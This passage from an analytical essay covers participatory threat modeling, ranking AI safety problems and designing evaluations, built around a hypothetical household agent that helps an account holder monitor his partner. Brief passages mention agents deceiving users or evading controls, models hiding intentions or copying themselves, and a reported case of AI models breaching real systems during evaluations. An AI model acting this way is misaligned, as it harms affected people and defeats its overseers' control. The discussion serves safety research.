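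Słupska and the researcher Leonie Tanczer developed a threat model of partner abuse that covers risks to people instead of risks to a system. Their example was a smart lock, which people open with a phone. Earlier analyses of smart locks assumed that the owner was trustworthy and looked for ways an intruder might get in. But an owner who abuses his partner can use the lock's ordinary functions to see when she comes and goes, let himself in after she has thrown him out, or delete her digital key while she is at work. Stronger encryption would not prevent this, because it would secure the owner's access.

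Diana Freed and colleagues found the same pattern in *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), a study with 89 participants, all survivors of partner abuse or professionals who support them. Many of the attacks they heard about required no technical skill. They called the typical attacker a UI-bound adversary, an authenticated user who does harm through the same screens and menus that everyone else uses.

This adversary changes the answers to all of Shostack's questions. The team is now working on both a lock and a household in which one person has more power than another. One thing that can go wrong is that the lock does exactly what its owner tells it to do. Possible remedies include giving every resident a list of the people who can see the entry log, and a key that the owner can't delete alone. To judge whether it has done a good job, the team has to ask whether the less powerful person is safer,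 which it can't learn by attacking the lock.

### Threats defined by the people at risk

Słupska also wanted to change who draws up threat models. In participatory threat modeling, the people at risk define the threats, usually in workshops. For *Participatory Threat Modelling* (2021), Slupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues held eight workshops, four in person in the United Kingdom and four online, with about 90 participants in total. Participants first discussed what they wanted to protect online and what made them feel threatened. The organizers then helped them change their settings, and the groups talked about cybersecurity more generally. People could type anonymous answers, which appeared on a shared screen so others could respond.

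Many participants mentioned passwords and online banking, but they often worried more about their reputations and relationships. One trans participant lived in a country where people cannot legally change their names to match their gender identity. The participant's online bank used their legal name, so every transaction risked outing them. A team looking for attacks would probably have missed this threat, because it involves no intruder and the bank's software works as intended.

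The participants had no part in designing the method, and most came from fairly privileged educational backgrounds. *They Look at Vulnerability and Use That to Abuse You* (Słupska, Cho and colleagues, 2022) reports on five workshops with people who had much less power, 32 migrant domestic workers in the United Kingdom. One coauthor came from the organization Voice of Domestic Workers. The workers named government surveillance as the main threat, followed by scams and harassment, and then employer monitoring.

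The workers' ordering makes sense if an employer can end a worker's job but immigration officials can end her stay in the country. An outsider would probably have started with the camera in the employer's kitchen. The workers' ordering also gives researchers a reason to ask who else can get the camera's recordings, as well as whether the employer is watching.

*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) bases its threat model on interviews instead of workshops. The interviews averaged over an hour each, with 18 domestic workers in the United Kingdom who used AI-equipped devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, both at work and in their own homes. The threat model includes cameras that analyze behavior or detect crying, and "orphaned" profiles that may remain on a system after the worker has left the job. It also treats the agency that places workers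 with families as an adversary, although the agency would not appear on a diagram of the house. Agencies offer vague contracts and little training, and they tend to side with employers in disputes, which makes it harder for a worker to object to a camera.

Employers and agencies are prominent in these interviews, while government surveillance came first in the earlier workshops. The participants may have differed, but the questions also differed, since the workshops covered privacy and security threats in general and the interviews covered smart devices. Researchers can therefore influence the answer to "What can go wrong?" by choosing what they ask participants to consider.

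The partner-abuse model also doesn't suit everyone. He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!*, held six workshops with 33 young women living alone in China. The women feared delivery drivers and other service workers getting into their homes, scammers using deepfakes to extort money from them or their parents, and surveillance by anyone from a stranger with a hidden camera to the state. They used smart home devices as "digital guardians", but these created new privacy risks. For these women, controlling a camera is a form of protection, whereas the domestic workers face cameras that someone else controls.

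### A household agent on another person's account

None of these studies covers an AI agent that runs a household, so the following threat model is a hypothetical example. The agent reads the family's mail, keeps the calendar, pays the bills and operates the cameras and the front door. Mark pays for it and holds the account. His partner, Anna, lives with him and, like the woman with the shared passwords, uses what he has set up. This arrangement is probably common, since earlier research that He and colleagues cite found that whoever installs a device generally sets the terms of its use.

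| Question | Starting from Mark, the account holder | Starting from Anna |
|---|---|---|
| What are we working on? | An agent that acts for its user | An agent that acts for one resident and holds data about everyone in the home |
| What can go wrong? | A hacker takes over the account, or the agent misunderstands or disobeys Mark | Mark asks whom Anna has been writing to, or tells the agent to lock her out, and it obeys |
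| What are we going to do about it? | Verify that it is Mark, ignore instructions from others, keep a full log for him | Limit what the agent may do to other adults, and let Anna see what it has recorded about her |
| Did we do a good job? | Attacks fail, and Mark gets what he asked for | Anna can use her home, money and messages without Mark's permission |

When the team models threats from Mark's position, obedience is a safeguard. OpenAI lists "instruction alignment" among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning that the model reliably follows instructions and that these instructions rule out ways of causing severe harm. But the harm to Anna comes from Mark's instructions. If he wants to know whenever she contacts her sister, an agent that understands him perfectly and never forgets is more dangerous to her than a clumsy one.

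Other protections can also work against Anna. Attackers sometimes hide commands in emails or web pages, so developers try to make agents ignore instructions that don't come from the user. If Anna asks the agent not to mention a medical appointment, it may ignore her request too. A full log lets Mark check that the agent is behaving properly, but it also gives him a detailed record of Anna's day.

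This doesn't mean the agent should secretly take Anna's side. Safety researchers have good reasons to fear an agent that deceives its user whenever it thinks it knows better, and OpenAI includes evading a user's controls in its definition of loss of control. Refusing openly would avoid deception, but Mark might guess the reason and punish Anna.

The agent could also be wrong about who is dangerous. Suppose a controlling partner holds the account in 2% of households, and a detector flags 80% of these partners but also 5% of other account holders. In 10,000 households, it would flag 160 of the 200 controlling partners and 490 of the 9,800 other account holders. About three-quarters of the people it flagged would be innocent, and some of them would be looking after a parent with dementia.

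A limit that applies to every household avoids some of these difficulties. If the agent never compiles one adult's movements and contacts for another, Mark learns nothing about Anna when it refuses. However, a broad version of this rule could also stop a woman who lives alone from using her camera to recognize a stranger who keeps coming back. The developer could treat residents differently from visitors, but would then have to decide whether a live-in nanny is a resident or a visitor. A developer who consulted only survivors of partner abuse might not have noticed this conflict, which is a practical reason for Harding's advice to start from several lives.

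A safety team could take the following questions from the rewritten threat model:

- How often do agents carry out an account holder's request to monitor, restrict or impersonate another adult in the home?
- Does training agents to follow instructions more reliably make them do this more often?
- Do defenses against hidden commands make agents ignore another resident's request for privacy?
- Can a resident or a domestic worker find out what the agent has recorded about them, and have it deleted when they leave, without the account holder's help?
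- Which kinds of refusal put the other person in more danger?

The second question may interest safety researchers most, because a yes would mean that a standard safety improvement has a downside they have not been measuring. A team could answer the first three questions with tests in simulated homes, but it would need survivors and their advocates to answer the last, since a simulated partner can't show what a real one would do after a refusal.

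### Small groups, prompting and weak uptake

A group of 32 people can easily miss a threat. If 5% of migrant domestic workers face a particular danger, a random group of 32 has about a 20% chance of including none of them. If only 1% face it, the chance rises to 72%. Recruitment can make the problem worse. He et al. found their 18 domestic workers through Facebook groups and university mailing lists, and accepted only people who had a smart device both at home and at work. They heard nothing new after the 16th interview, but a cleaner without a smart speaker of her own might have told them something different.

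These numbers matter less for listing threats than for ranking them. One credible account is enough to put a threat on the list. A ranking by 32 people could change with another 32, and it measures their concern rather than how often each threat occurs.

Facilitators can also influence which threats participants raise. At the 2021 workshops, the organizers first described their own backgrounds and motives, and Slupska and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the participants. He and colleagues acknowledge similar priming effects in their workshops with Chinese women. In the interviews with domestic workers, participants had different ideas of what "AI features" were, so the researchers asked about specific examples, such as whether a camera could detect crying. This made the answers easier to compare, but it may have prompted people who had never heard of crying detection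 to start worrying about it. A team can reduce the problem by asking first about an ordinary day, as with Ruth, and noting which threats people raise before anyone mentions a feature.

Even a sound threat model may have no effect on a product. In *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers who study threats from the point of view of the people facing them. The researchers described emotional strain, ethical dilemmas and structural barriers that kept their findings from changing anything. While recruiting interviewees, Usman and colleagues found that many people who had written earlier papers no longer worked in the area. Eighteen of the 23 worked at academic institutions, so the study provides little evidence about how product designers view this research. Designers might find the results too general, or might never have come across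 them.

The workshops with migrant domestic workers and with Chinese women each led to a safety guide for the people concerned. Researchers can publish a guide without a company's cooperation, and it may well help, but it leaves the work of staying safe to those at risk. Anna can't change the defaults of Mark's agent, however good her guide is. This kind of research has to reach the people who approve threat models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves them, at least for the categories the company tracks.

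### Dangers nobody has lived through

Threat models based only on people's experience would leave out the dangers that developers wrote their frameworks to address. Domestic workers can describe life under a camera because they have experienced it, but nobody has yet lived through a pandemic designed with an AI model or the permanent loss of control over an AI system. OpenAI recognizes that its own experience has the same limit, since it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

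A defender of Harding can reply that the participants' role is to supply questions about institutions, not forecasts. A hospital cleaner can't say whether a model could help somebody design a virus, but she may know that colleagues without sick pay come to work with a fever and tell no one. Anthropic plans to recommend policies for the early detection of novel biological threats, and a policy that relies on workers reporting their symptoms could fail for that reason. Her experience could therefore lead researchers to ask how long an outbreak could spread among people who can't afford to report it.

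The reply works for every part of a threat model that involves an existing institution, including AI companies. If a developer relies on contractors to check an agent's logs for signs of deception, the contractors may know that nobody could read the logs properly in the time allowed. But they can't tell from this whether a model can hide its intentions from a careful reader or copy itself to another computer. Researchers have to run experiments on models to answer those questions, whether or not a workshop raises them. Participants' experience is also a poor guide to the probability of an unprecedented disaster, which matters when a team chooses between problems.

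Some dangers, however, soon stop being unprecedented. Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. A safety team can now ask staff at the affected organizations how they noticed, whom they could reach at the developer, and what they had to repair. These people had to deal with the consequences of tests they had no say in, even if most of them are far less marginalized than Anna or a migrant nanny.

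## Choosing which problems to work on

No team can work on every danger in a threat model. Many funders and career advisers in AI safety choose between problems by ranking them on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Someone first has to list the problems and estimate how each one scores on these criteria, and strong objectivity has most of its effect at that stage.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

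The ranking estimates how much good an extra dollar or an extra year of work would do. This is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ increase in resources) × (increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

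The middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per dollar. The first factor is importance, which is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours estimates by asking what share of the problem people would solve if they doubled the resources. The third is neglectedness, which is high when others spend little, because an extra $1 million doubles a budget of $1 million but adds only 0.1% to a budget of $1 billion.

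Suppose a problem kills 10,000 people a year, $1 million a year is spent on it, and doubling that spending would save 1% of the victims. The extra $1 million would then save 100 lives. If spending were $100 million and doubling it still saved 1%, each extra million would save about one life.

The funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) created the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it further. According to *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of the method, the funder now gives importance significantly more weight than it did a decade ago, and tractability somewhat less. It found tractability hard to predict. For example, it was an early supporter of a campaign for more housing that has since won major reforms in New York and California.

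*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) applied two of the three factors, importance and tractability, to technical research on AI safety. In the survey, 53 experts rated areas from a list of 105 on both factors, using a scale from 1 to 5. Each area's score was its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating. The top area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 out of 25. Only three people rated its importance, and all of them gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have dropped to third place. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

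### Where shared assumptions can enter

A ranking can include only problems that somebody has thought of. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection*, an older page, describes an internal list of causes that staff came across in conversations, reading and other foundations' work. O'Brien and colleagues took their list mainly from recent research papers and revised it with about 15 experts. To keep the survey technical, they left out sociotechnical work, which studies how AI systems interact with people and institutions.

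They then recruited mainly people whose papers they had cited as examples. They asked respondents to name missing areas, but people who wrote the papers behind a list are poorly placed to notice what they have all overlooked. They also dropped 29 areas because too few respondents had rated them. An overlooked problem could be dropped this way even after someone put it on the list, because few experts would know enough to rate it.

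The unit used to measure harm can also favor some problems over others. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether solving a problem would reduce the risk of losing more than 100 lives or $10 billion, so the harm to Anna counts only if someone adds it to the harm in many other households. 80,000 Hours uses several measures, including extinction risk, economic output and years of healthy life, and scores each problem on the one where solving it would do the most good. If household agents left some women with less money, worse health and less freedom, only the largest of these losses would count, and the measures don't include freedom.

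Many of the probabilities come from experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For 18 of 24 risks, they estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable.

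However, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions to take part. Of the experts, 79% were from Europe or North America and 68% were men. Sharing reasons can correct a misunderstanding, but it can't expose a belief that everyone on the panel holds, as the complaint counts showed. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a security disaster may be easier to picture than a gradual social change, which could affect the ratings.

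It also matters whom a funder counts as already working on a problem. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, from groups that consciously focus on the problem, though it notes that most progress against ageing probably comes from medical research with other aims. It accounts for such indirect effort by lowering its estimate of tractability, because doubling the direct effort will solve less if others have already tried the promising approaches.

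This adjustment works only if the person making the estimate knows about the indirect effort. A funder who has never spoken to anyone at a women's shelter may not know that the staff spend hours helping residents regain control of their phones. If the funder counts $1 million of effort when there is $10 million, the problem looks ten times as neglected as it is. The funder may then pay for a safety guide that the shelters already have.

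### When a new candidate changes the ranking

In the invented example below, a problem's score is its scale times the share of it that one more team would solve. That share combines tractability and neglectedness. Problem A could be losing control of an AI system, and problem C could be a household agent that helps Mark control Anna.

| Problem | Scale | Share one more team would solve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
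| A | 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 |
| B | 500 | 0.01 | 5 |
| C, found by starting elsewhere | 800 | 0.02 | 16 |

A team that knows only about A and B will work on A. If it then starts from Anna's life and finds C, it should switch to C. More careful estimates for A and B would not have led it to C.

Now suppose that A's scale is 1,000,000, because losing control could end civilization. A then scores 1,000 and still ranks first after C is found. Even if one team could solve C completely, C would score only 800. With the shares in the table, C ranks first only if A's scale is below 16,000.

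Problems can differ greatly in scale. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* notes that the 80,000 Hours scores allow scale to vary by eight orders of magnitude and tractability by four, but argues that tractability actually varies by only two or three. A newly discovered problem will therefore seldom rank above a vastly larger one just because it is easier to solve. It may be more likely to do so if almost nobody is working on it, since neglectedness can vary by six orders of magnitude.

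Looking for new candidates is most useful, then, when the leading problems are of similar size. If A is far ahead, a team would do better to look for overlooked ways of working on A. If one team would solve 0.00102 of A instead of 0.001, A's score would rise by 20 points, which is more than C's entire score. Contractors who have too little time to read an agent's logs might be able to point out such an improvement.

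The example may unfairly favor C, because C is a specific danger that somebody noticed in one kind of household, while A is a broad category. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health. A fairer test would compare C with an equally specific part of A.

C's lead is also small. Its score is only 1.6 times A's, and 80,000 Hours treats differences of up to about thirtyfold as close calls. In the second version, A's score is about 62 times C's, but 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident only at a hundredfold difference.

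### Funding a portfolio

A funder with several teams need not put all of them on the top problem. 80,000 Hours advises large groups to spread out, because people take the best opportunities first and later work achieves less. Suppose that the second team on a problem achieves half as much as the first, the third team a third as much, and so on. This is close to the logarithmic pattern that 80,000 Hours considers most likely. A funder with ten teams would do the most good by dividing them like this:

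| Situation | Teams on A | Teams on B | Teams on C | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found C | 7 | 3 | – | 35 |
| The funder knows about C | 3 | 1 | 6 | 63 |
| The funder knows about C, and A's scale is 1,000,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2,929 |

In the second row, C gets most of the teams, but A and B keep some, so a mistake about C's score would do less damage than if the funder had moved every team to C.

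The funder can also work out whether to use a team to search for new problems. If nobody has found C, the tenth team adds only 1.4 points. If this team instead searches before the others start, the other nine will score about 60 in total if it finds C and 34 if it finds nothing. The search is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is more than about 5.5%. But if A's scale is 1,000,000, taking the tenth team off A loses 100 points and finding C gains nothing, because C would get its first team only after A had 62.

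Coefficient Giving also splits its resources between several broad approaches to doing good, each based on a different worldview, because it is unsure which moral outlook is right. Suppose A's enormous scale comes from future generations, and a funder reserves two of its ten teams for work that benefits people alive today. With eight teams already on A, the two reserved teams would go to C. A problem found by starting from Anna's life can therefore receive money even when another problem is far larger. But someone still has to choose the worldviews, and that list can have gaps too.

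### The case for the existing ranking

Defenders of the ranking can argue that it already serves many of the people Harding had in mind. Coefficient Giving developed it as an alternative to choosing causes because they are familiar or come with a moving story. A stranger's life counts as much as a neighbor's in the ranking. It also favors neglected problems, which often affect people without money or influence.

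Lead poisoning is a good example. It kills more than 1.5 million people a year, but philanthropists spent only about $10–15 million a year on it before Coefficient Giving launched a fund in 2024. The fund spent $42 million in its first year. There was already evidence that action could work. After researchers found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the authorities acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%.

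80,000 Hours' scoring also gives extra weight to the poor. It treats a $30 billion rise in the income of the world's poorest two billion people as equal to $1 trillion in global output, so a dollar counts about 33 times as much if it goes to them. A researcher who instead starts from the marginalized people she happens to meet may neglect people far away who suffer more.

Counting everyone equally is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the ranking ignores the powerless. But it doesn't help with problems missing from the list, because it only affects harms that someone has counted.

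Future people pose a harder challenge to Harding's method. They can't vote, complain or come to a workshop, and 80,000 Hours thinks society dramatically undervalues their interests. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future, and a research team lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. That would save a million lives on average, far more than the team could hope to save by making household agents safer. On this view, future people vastly outnumber the living and have less say than any of them, but a method that starts only from the living leaves them out.

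In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter but criticize this kind of calculation. They object that its probabilities are experts' personal judgments, unlike the observed frequencies of a coin toss. They also argue that it favors whatever is easy to quantify, so dignity and human rights get too little weight beside trillions of possible lives.

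Uncertainty alone doesn't make the risk small. If the estimate of a million lives is a hundred times too high, the team still saves 10,000. The point about rights is stronger, because someone who thinks no benefit can justify violating rights won't trade them for any number of lives. A funder could respond by ruling out projects that violate rights and using the ranking to choose among the rest.

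Müller and Spielkamp also suggest that the calculations may leave out complicated routes to disaster. For instance, human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against a threat to humanity's existence. They admit that this needs evidence. If they are right, the scale of a problem like C could be much larger than a count of its present victims would show, even for somebody who cares mainly about future generations.

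### Starting from lives that do not exist yet

Harding's method cannot strictly start from the lives of people who do not exist yet, although they fit part of the description of marginalized lives. Today's institutions will harm them, and they have no say in those institutions. But Harding wanted research to begin from "determinate, objective locations" in a social order and from what people do there, and future people do not yet have a location or do anything. A researcher could imagine the life of someone in 2150, but the imagined person, like a language model playing Ruth, would be a poor substitute for a real one.

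A more promising extension of Harding's method is to start from people who live with decisions made before they were born. For example, a woman might live below an abandoned mine whose owner has gone out of business. Nobody kept a record of what the company buried, and she can't afford to have her well tested. Her situation raises questions that also apply to AI. Which of a developer's decisions will later generations be unable to reverse? Who will keep the records of how a system was trained? Who will pay for the damage if the company has closed?

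A safety team might well think of these questions without her. Her life also doesn't indicate how likely extinction is, and extinction would leave nobody to live with the consequences. The ranking can give weight to people whom no researcher can consult, which is an advantage over Harding's method.

Strong reflexivity still applies to those who speak for future people. Unlike Ruth, who can correct a researcher who misdescribes data workers, people living in 2150 can't correct today's funders for misjudging their needs. A funder can at least check whether its view of what future people need has ever led it to drop a project it already favored.

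### Incident databases and public surveys

Workshops and interviews can take months, so a team that could find C by searching a database would have little reason to run them.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) tried a check of this kind in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They extracted 2,863 distinct risks from model cards on Hugging Face, in which developers describe their models. They compared these with 967 risks identified by researchers, which MIT's AI Risk Repository had collected from 43 frameworks, and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents, 17% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the developers'. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues concluded that both developers and researchers neglect fraud and manipulation.

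The evidence is stronger for developers than for researchers. The gap between 17% and 22% is small, and the two figures measure different things. A researcher needs to list fraud only once, however many people lose money to it, while the database can record each reported case. The developers' percentages are also flawed because they count all 37,401 mentions of risks in the model cards, including text that developers copied from one another. Still, about 85% of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks contained no substantive information, mostly because developers had left the template unchanged.

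The comparison drew attention to fraud without any interviews, which counts against the idea that researchers must start from marginalized lives to notice what experts overlook. In one of the incidents, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada, so a database can also lead researchers to people with little power.

But a harm can appear in such a database only after somebody notices it and a journalist reports it. Anna may not know that the agent is watching her, and nobody would report Ruth's label as an incident. Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18% of the researchers' risks but only 4% of the incidents, and Rao and colleagues think slow harms are less likely to make the news. A funder who relied on incidents alone would miss these harms and give no weight to a disaster that has never happened.

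A survey can reach people whose experiences never make the news. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 participants in the United States to imagine a situation involving a fictional chatbot, such as asking it for recipes when cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. Some participants read only the situation and described what could go wrong, while others also read about a failure, such as a recipe that contained nuts. The median participant took about seven minutes, and payments to participants totaled roughly $1,750.

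When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 27% of the answers mentioned made-up information and 28% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or the misuse of data, although both are common in reported incidents. The survey may exaggerate this gap, because most of the situations made the participant the user, and people may not readily imagine themselves doing harm. When participants explained their general opinion of AI's impact, 11.6% mentioned environmental harm, which earlier surveys had seldom found to be a major concern. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study already ranked environmental harm among the most persistent risks, so it would not have been a new candidate problem for them.

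The sample was also far from marginalized in one important respect, because 93% had used generative AI and so most saw it as customers. The 6.5% who had not used it, about 60 people, mentioned the misuse of data more often. Perhaps people outside a company's market notice things that its customers miss, but some of these non-users may have avoided AI because they already objected to how companies collect data. A larger survey could ask people when they learned how companies collect data and when they decided not to use AI.

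A team can begin with the database and the survey, which need fewer resources than interviews, and then interview only people whose problems are unlikely to appear in either, such as those who share a home with the account holder or label data for a platform. It can list its candidate problems before the interviews and score any new ones afterwards. If the interviews add only problems that score too low to be assigned a team, the database and the survey were enough.

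## Designing evaluations

A developer could accept all of Anna's threat model and still release an agent that helps Mark watch her, because nobody tested whether it would. A safety team has to build an evaluation to find out how often agents carry out such requests, and the team can overlook Anna's situation at any stage.

### The stages of an evaluation

AI researchers cannot directly measure how harmful a model is, just as social scientists cannot directly measure how democratic a country is. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend borrowing a procedure from the social sciences. Researchers start with a background concept, which includes everything people might mean by a word. They narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to things they can observe. They then build instruments, such as instructions for annotators and rules for adding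 up scores, and use them to produce measurements.

Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and count how often a model likens one of these groups to an animal, an object or a disease. A colleague could point out, without reading any code, that this definition leaves out slurs. This is why Wallach and colleagues want to settle the definition before anyone builds the test. Members of marginalized communities can then argue about what the test should measure, even if they have never written software.

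The table below divides the work into six stages. Wallach and colleagues treat labels and scoring as parts of the instrument. Their four levels do not include a pass mark, which is the score at which a developer has to act. The right-hand column is a proposal that applies Harding's standard to the invented household agent.

| Stage | Starting from Mark | Starting from Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Is the agent safe for its user? | Is it safe for everyone in the home? |
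| Definition | Harm means disobeying Mark or leaking his data | Harm also means helping one adult to monitor, restrict or impersonate another |
| Test items | Attacks by strangers and ambiguous instructions | Everyday requests from an account holder, based on survivors' accounts |
| Labels | Crowdworkers judge whether the agent did as Mark asked | Survivors and their advocates also judge, and give reasons |
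| Scoring | One average over all requests | A separate score for requests that affect another resident, and a count of needless refusals |
| Pass mark | The agent does better than the last one | The agent stays below a fixed rate of harm to other residents, whatever its average |

Statistics can't determine which concept an evaluation should measure. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests and argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and praises people. What counts as intelligence has therefore depended on what people wanted from the test. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first one in 1905 to help institutions identify students with learning difficulties. "Safe" is arguably thick as well, since calling an agent safe both describes its behavior and recommends it. A team therefore has to decide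 whose safety it means before it can measure safety.

The test items are harder to write from Anna's side. Suppose Mark asks the agent when Anna usually gets home. A considerate partner cooking dinner might ask the same thing, so an annotator who sees only that sentence can't label the answer. The item needs a history, such as Mark having asked eleven times this week, and survivors are likely to know which histories are realistic.

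An average score can also hide the result. If 1% of test items concern another resident, an agent can fail all of them and still score 99%.

A team also has to check whether its scores mean anything outside the test. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that choosing among the several standards of validity involves values. One common standard is whether a score predicts outcomes people consider important. Customer complaints could miss Anna's case, as they missed some of the harm in the phone app example. Reports from shelter staff would be a better check, though harder to collect.

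Mistakes at these stages can last. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe a feedback loop in which researchers build models to do well on an established benchmark, and the models' success further entrenches the benchmark. If an early benchmark for household agents leaves out the other residents, later teams will have a reason to leave them out too, so that they can compare their results with earlier ones.

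### DisaBench

Microsoft researchers built *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) to measure harms to disabled people that ordinary safety benchmarks miss, and disabled people helped to define those harms. In two of its examples, the harmful answer contains no slur or threat. A blind user who asks how to cook an egg is told to touch the hot pan, and someone who is afraid to leave the house gets a thorough list of everything that could go wrong outside.

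The team began without a list of harms. Disabled people and red-teaming specialists tried out several models, and more than 100 disabled people took part in five one-hour online workshops. The team then used five further working sessions to turn the problems they had found into categories. Each category had to be observable in a model's answers and meaningful to the people it would affect, and disabled contributors could in effect veto any that did not meet both conditions. Few research participants have this kind of power, which Harding demands for women when she calls for them to be active directors of agendas that concern them.

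The result was twelve categories, including physical harm, stereotyping, pity, erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) and "digital strain", which covers answers so long or disorganized that they overload some readers. Members of the team then wrote 175 prompts, 81 benign and 94 adversarial, about areas of life such as work, health care and voting. Three models answered every prompt, giving 525 responses. Four annotators with experience of disability labeled the responses, two for each, without knowing which model had produced them. When the two disagreed, a fifth person decided.

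| Responses | Share labeled harmful |
|---|---|
| All | 23.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.0% |
| Grok-3 | 22.9% |
| Phi-4 | 16.0% |
| About vision | 37.3% |
| About hearing and speech | 30.0% |
| About neurodiversity and learning | 17.5% |

Benign questions led to harmful answers 13.9% of the time. The annotators' ratings of prompt harmfulness explained only about 1% of the variation in whether the answer was harmful. A team that tested only the most alarming prompts would therefore have missed many of the harmful answers. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about models in use now.

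The difference between vision and neurodiversity is harder to interpret. It appears in all three models and in nine of the ten categories where the team could compare the two, so a single odd category can't explain it. But people wrote the prompts for each disability separately, and the vision prompts may have been more difficult. A fairer comparison would use requests that differ only in the disability they mention, where that makes sense.

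### Weak points of DisaBench

The team recruited its workshop participants through a disability employee network, so they probably had jobs. People whom employers have turned away may know more about harmful career advice, one of the twelve categories. The annotators had experience of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental illness and low vision, but Kim, Tanase and Mallon say their team had no direct experience of deafness. All three were also annotators, so they judged responses by categories they had helped to create. They acknowledge that working for an AI developer may have inclined them toward harms the company could fix.

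The labels are a more serious problem, because the two annotators disagreed on 143 responses, or 27.2%. Average agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.18 for erasure and only 0.09 for pity. The pity figure comes from 33 responses, to eleven prompts across three models, and could easily have been higher or lower.

Kim, Tanase and Mallon think that disabled people really do disagree about pity, and that the guidelines were not at fault, because the same guidelines led to good agreement on physical harm. But the guidelines could still be at fault, since they may have been clear about physical harm and vague about pity.

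An expert in red teaming who had no experience of disability settled the disputes. This is an odd choice for a project whose premise is that such experience is needed to recognize the harms, and Kim, Tanase and Mallon report that the expert flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. The annotators agreed that about 67 responses were harmful, and the expert added 57, so nearly half of the harmful labels depended on one outsider's judgment.

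Kim, Tanase and Mallon conclude that annotators with lived experience catch what standard evaluation misses, but they compared these annotators only with two automated classifiers, which flagged 1% and 2% of the harmful responses. The classifiers mainly detect hate speech and other overt violations, so they were bound to miss bad advice about frying eggs. The study did not compare the annotators with general raters, who might also have objected to advice that a blind cook touch a hot pan.

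A better test would give the same 525 responses to three groups: disabled annotators using the DisaBench guidelines, people without disabilities using the same guidelines, and people without disabilities using a general safety policy. If the second group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from the categories, and once disabled people had written them, others could do the labeling. If the second group missed many harms, disabled people would have to do the labeling too. This proposed experiment bears directly on Harding's view that outsiders can learn to start from lives unlike their own.

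### Rubrics written with communities

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) looked further into who can apply a definition once a community has helped to write it. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, they worked with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the United Kingdom, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, both in southern India. In hour-long workshops, the participants discussed photographs and AI images of six objects, such as a guide cane, a drum and a racing boat, and explained what made a picture right or wrong. The researchers turned their answers into rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, and an image had to meet every criterion to pass.

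The participants contributed knowledge that a language model lacked. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a rubric for a braille notetaker that required a display for visual feedback, which is of no use to a blind person, but its rubric for a Kerala saree was much like the participants' own. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but the participants also contributed preferences. Some notetakers have an ordinary keyboard and others a braille one, so a picture of either would be accurate. The blind participants wanted the braille keyboard shown, partly because showing it supports their campaign for public spending on accessible technology.

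Johnson and colleagues then applied the rubrics to 300 new images, 50 of each object. The researchers labeled 40% of the guide canes as passing, but none of the racing boats. GPT-4o's automated judgments matched these labels on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object.

GPT-4o agreed with the researchers on 82% of the notetaker images, but only 8% of those images passed, so a judge that rejected every image would have agreed on 92%. Across all the objects, GPT-4o clearly beat blanket rejection only for the guide cane. It could tell that a cane was white, but it was wrong more than half the time about whether braille dots were arranged correctly. An automated judge may therefore fail on the parts of the rubric that depend on a community's knowledge.

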